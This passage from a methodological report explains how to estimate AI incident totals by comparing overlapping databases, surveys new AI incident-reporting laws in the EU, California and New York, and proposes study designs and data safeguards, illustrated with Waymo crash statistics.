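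Suppose database A lists 300 incidents, database B lists 200, and 60 are in both. A has therefore caught 60 of B's 200 incidents, or 30%. If A also caught 30% of all incidents, the total is 300 / 0.30 = 1,000. As a formula:

estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

With 60 shared incidents, random error alone gives a range of roughly 800 to 1,200. The larger problem is that the method assumes an incident in one database is no more likely than others to be in the second, which is false when both databases rely on the same newspapers. If shared sources raise the overlap to 120, A appears to have caught 60% of all incidents and the estimate drops to 500, although the true number is the same. Differences in visibility also lower the estimate, because a fatal crash tends to be in both databases and a biased credit decision in neither. The estimate is therefore usually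 a minimum.

Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If the researchers recognise only 45 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate rises to 1,333.

The method works best with two lists from unrelated sources, such as a news-based database and a set of court cases. It can then show whether a law changed reporting. Suppose that in the year before a law, a database has 300 incidents and includes 60 of 200 court cases. In the year after, it has 360 incidents and includes 90 of 200 court cases. The database's incident count rose by 20%, but its share of the court cases rose from 30% to 45%, so the estimated number of harms fell from 1,000 to 800. This comparison is valid only if the law did not also change which cases reach court, which researchers would have to check.

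### The new reporting duties

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could eventually supply better data than newspapers. The table lists the main laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Are reports public? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, reported to the EU's AI Office | No duty to publish | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
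| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, reported to national authorities | No duty to publish | Formally since August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches, loss of control | No, but the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027 | Since January 2026 |
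| New York, RAISE Act | A few large developers | Similar to California | No duty to publish reports | From January 2027 |

Article 73 applies to few systems so far because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Most high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, now have until December 2027 to comply, and AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, has until August 2028.

None of these laws will give researchers a count of everyday harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and that nobody has to combine the reports that reach different authorities. Researchers also can't add European and Californian reports together, because the two laws define harms differently, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues cited in *Mapping General-Purpose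 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Neither law requires companies to report near misses. They also have no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, so a chatbot that slightly harmed thousands of people might never appear in the reports.

California's category of reportable incidents is so narrow that its count may be zero for years, which would be only weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. If they happened once a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years.

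Regulators could publish the percentage of incidents they receive that also appear in the AI Incident Database each year, without publishing any company's report. Researchers could then estimate the probability that a serious incident appears in the database and see whether it was changing.

### Comparisons that the dates allow

Different starting dates made the breach-notification study possible, but they help much less with the AI laws. New York's law will begin a year after California's, yet the developers it covers already have to report in California, so comparing the two states would provide no control group. The reports cannot provide a baseline either, because nobody had to file them before the laws began.

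In principle, researchers could compare developers just above and just below California's computing threshold. However, there are few such companies, and a developer could train a model slightly below the threshold to avoid the law.

Researchers could study the effect of the EU's high-risk rules by following the same kind of hiring tool in EU countries and in similar countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland. They could survey job applicants in both places about automated rejections, explanations and appeals. Comparing hiring tools with AI for lifts within the EU would be weaker, because the products have little in common and their sellers' duties start only eight months apart, in December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement of the rules leaves about a year to collect baseline data, which can't be collected once the rules apply.

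### Cheaper safeguards

Publishers of incident data and indices could remove several sources of error without running a study of this kind, for example by keeping dated copies that never change. In Waymo's release covering the period to March 2026, the benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco was 7.25 injury crashes per million miles. In the release to June, it was 6.71. Waymo recalculates the benchmark as its own routes change, so a study that cites it without a date may be impossible to reproduce. Waymo (2025) publishes release notes that list changes, such as an outcome it has dropped from a file. The *Mapping* study goes further by giving the date of its data (30 July 2026) and depositing numbered snapshots. The AI Incident Database could freeze its yearly counts in the same way.

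Double coding takes more work, but a second coder could score only a random sample of 100 entries, and the publisher could report the chance-corrected agreement. Teoh and colleagues based each final code on the agreement of two of the three authors and discussed the rest. They consider reading every description unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

Publishing raw scores lets outsiders find mistakes and try other weights. NHTSA releases each crash report, but companies may ask it to withhold the description as confidential. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had gaps, and some were blank.

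A negative control is an outcome that the rule should not affect but that shares its reporting bias with the outcome being studied. Suppose a country passes a law on deepfake scams, and recorded deepfake incidents rise by 50%. If recorded incidents involving hiring tools rise by 40% over the same period, most of the increase in deepfake incidents probably comes from greater attention to AI in general. The control would miss a bias specific to deepfakes, such as extra reports from a new complaints line for victims.

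Researchers who don't know the reporting probability should publish a range of estimates, because a single figure would overstate what they know. If reported incidents rise from 100 to 120 after a law passes, and the probability of reporting could have risen by between 0% and 50%, harm changed by somewhere between −20% and +20%, a range that does not show whether the law worked.

Crash data illustrate how wide such ranges can be. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the IIHS sample. Their crash rate was 88% below that of human drivers when counting only the 25 crashes that the researchers were confident a person would report, and 83% above it when counting all 372. The second figure is unrealistic because it compares all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only the crashes that humans reported. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if about 203 of the 372 crashes were serious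 enough for a person to report, but the researchers found only 64, even including doubtful cases.
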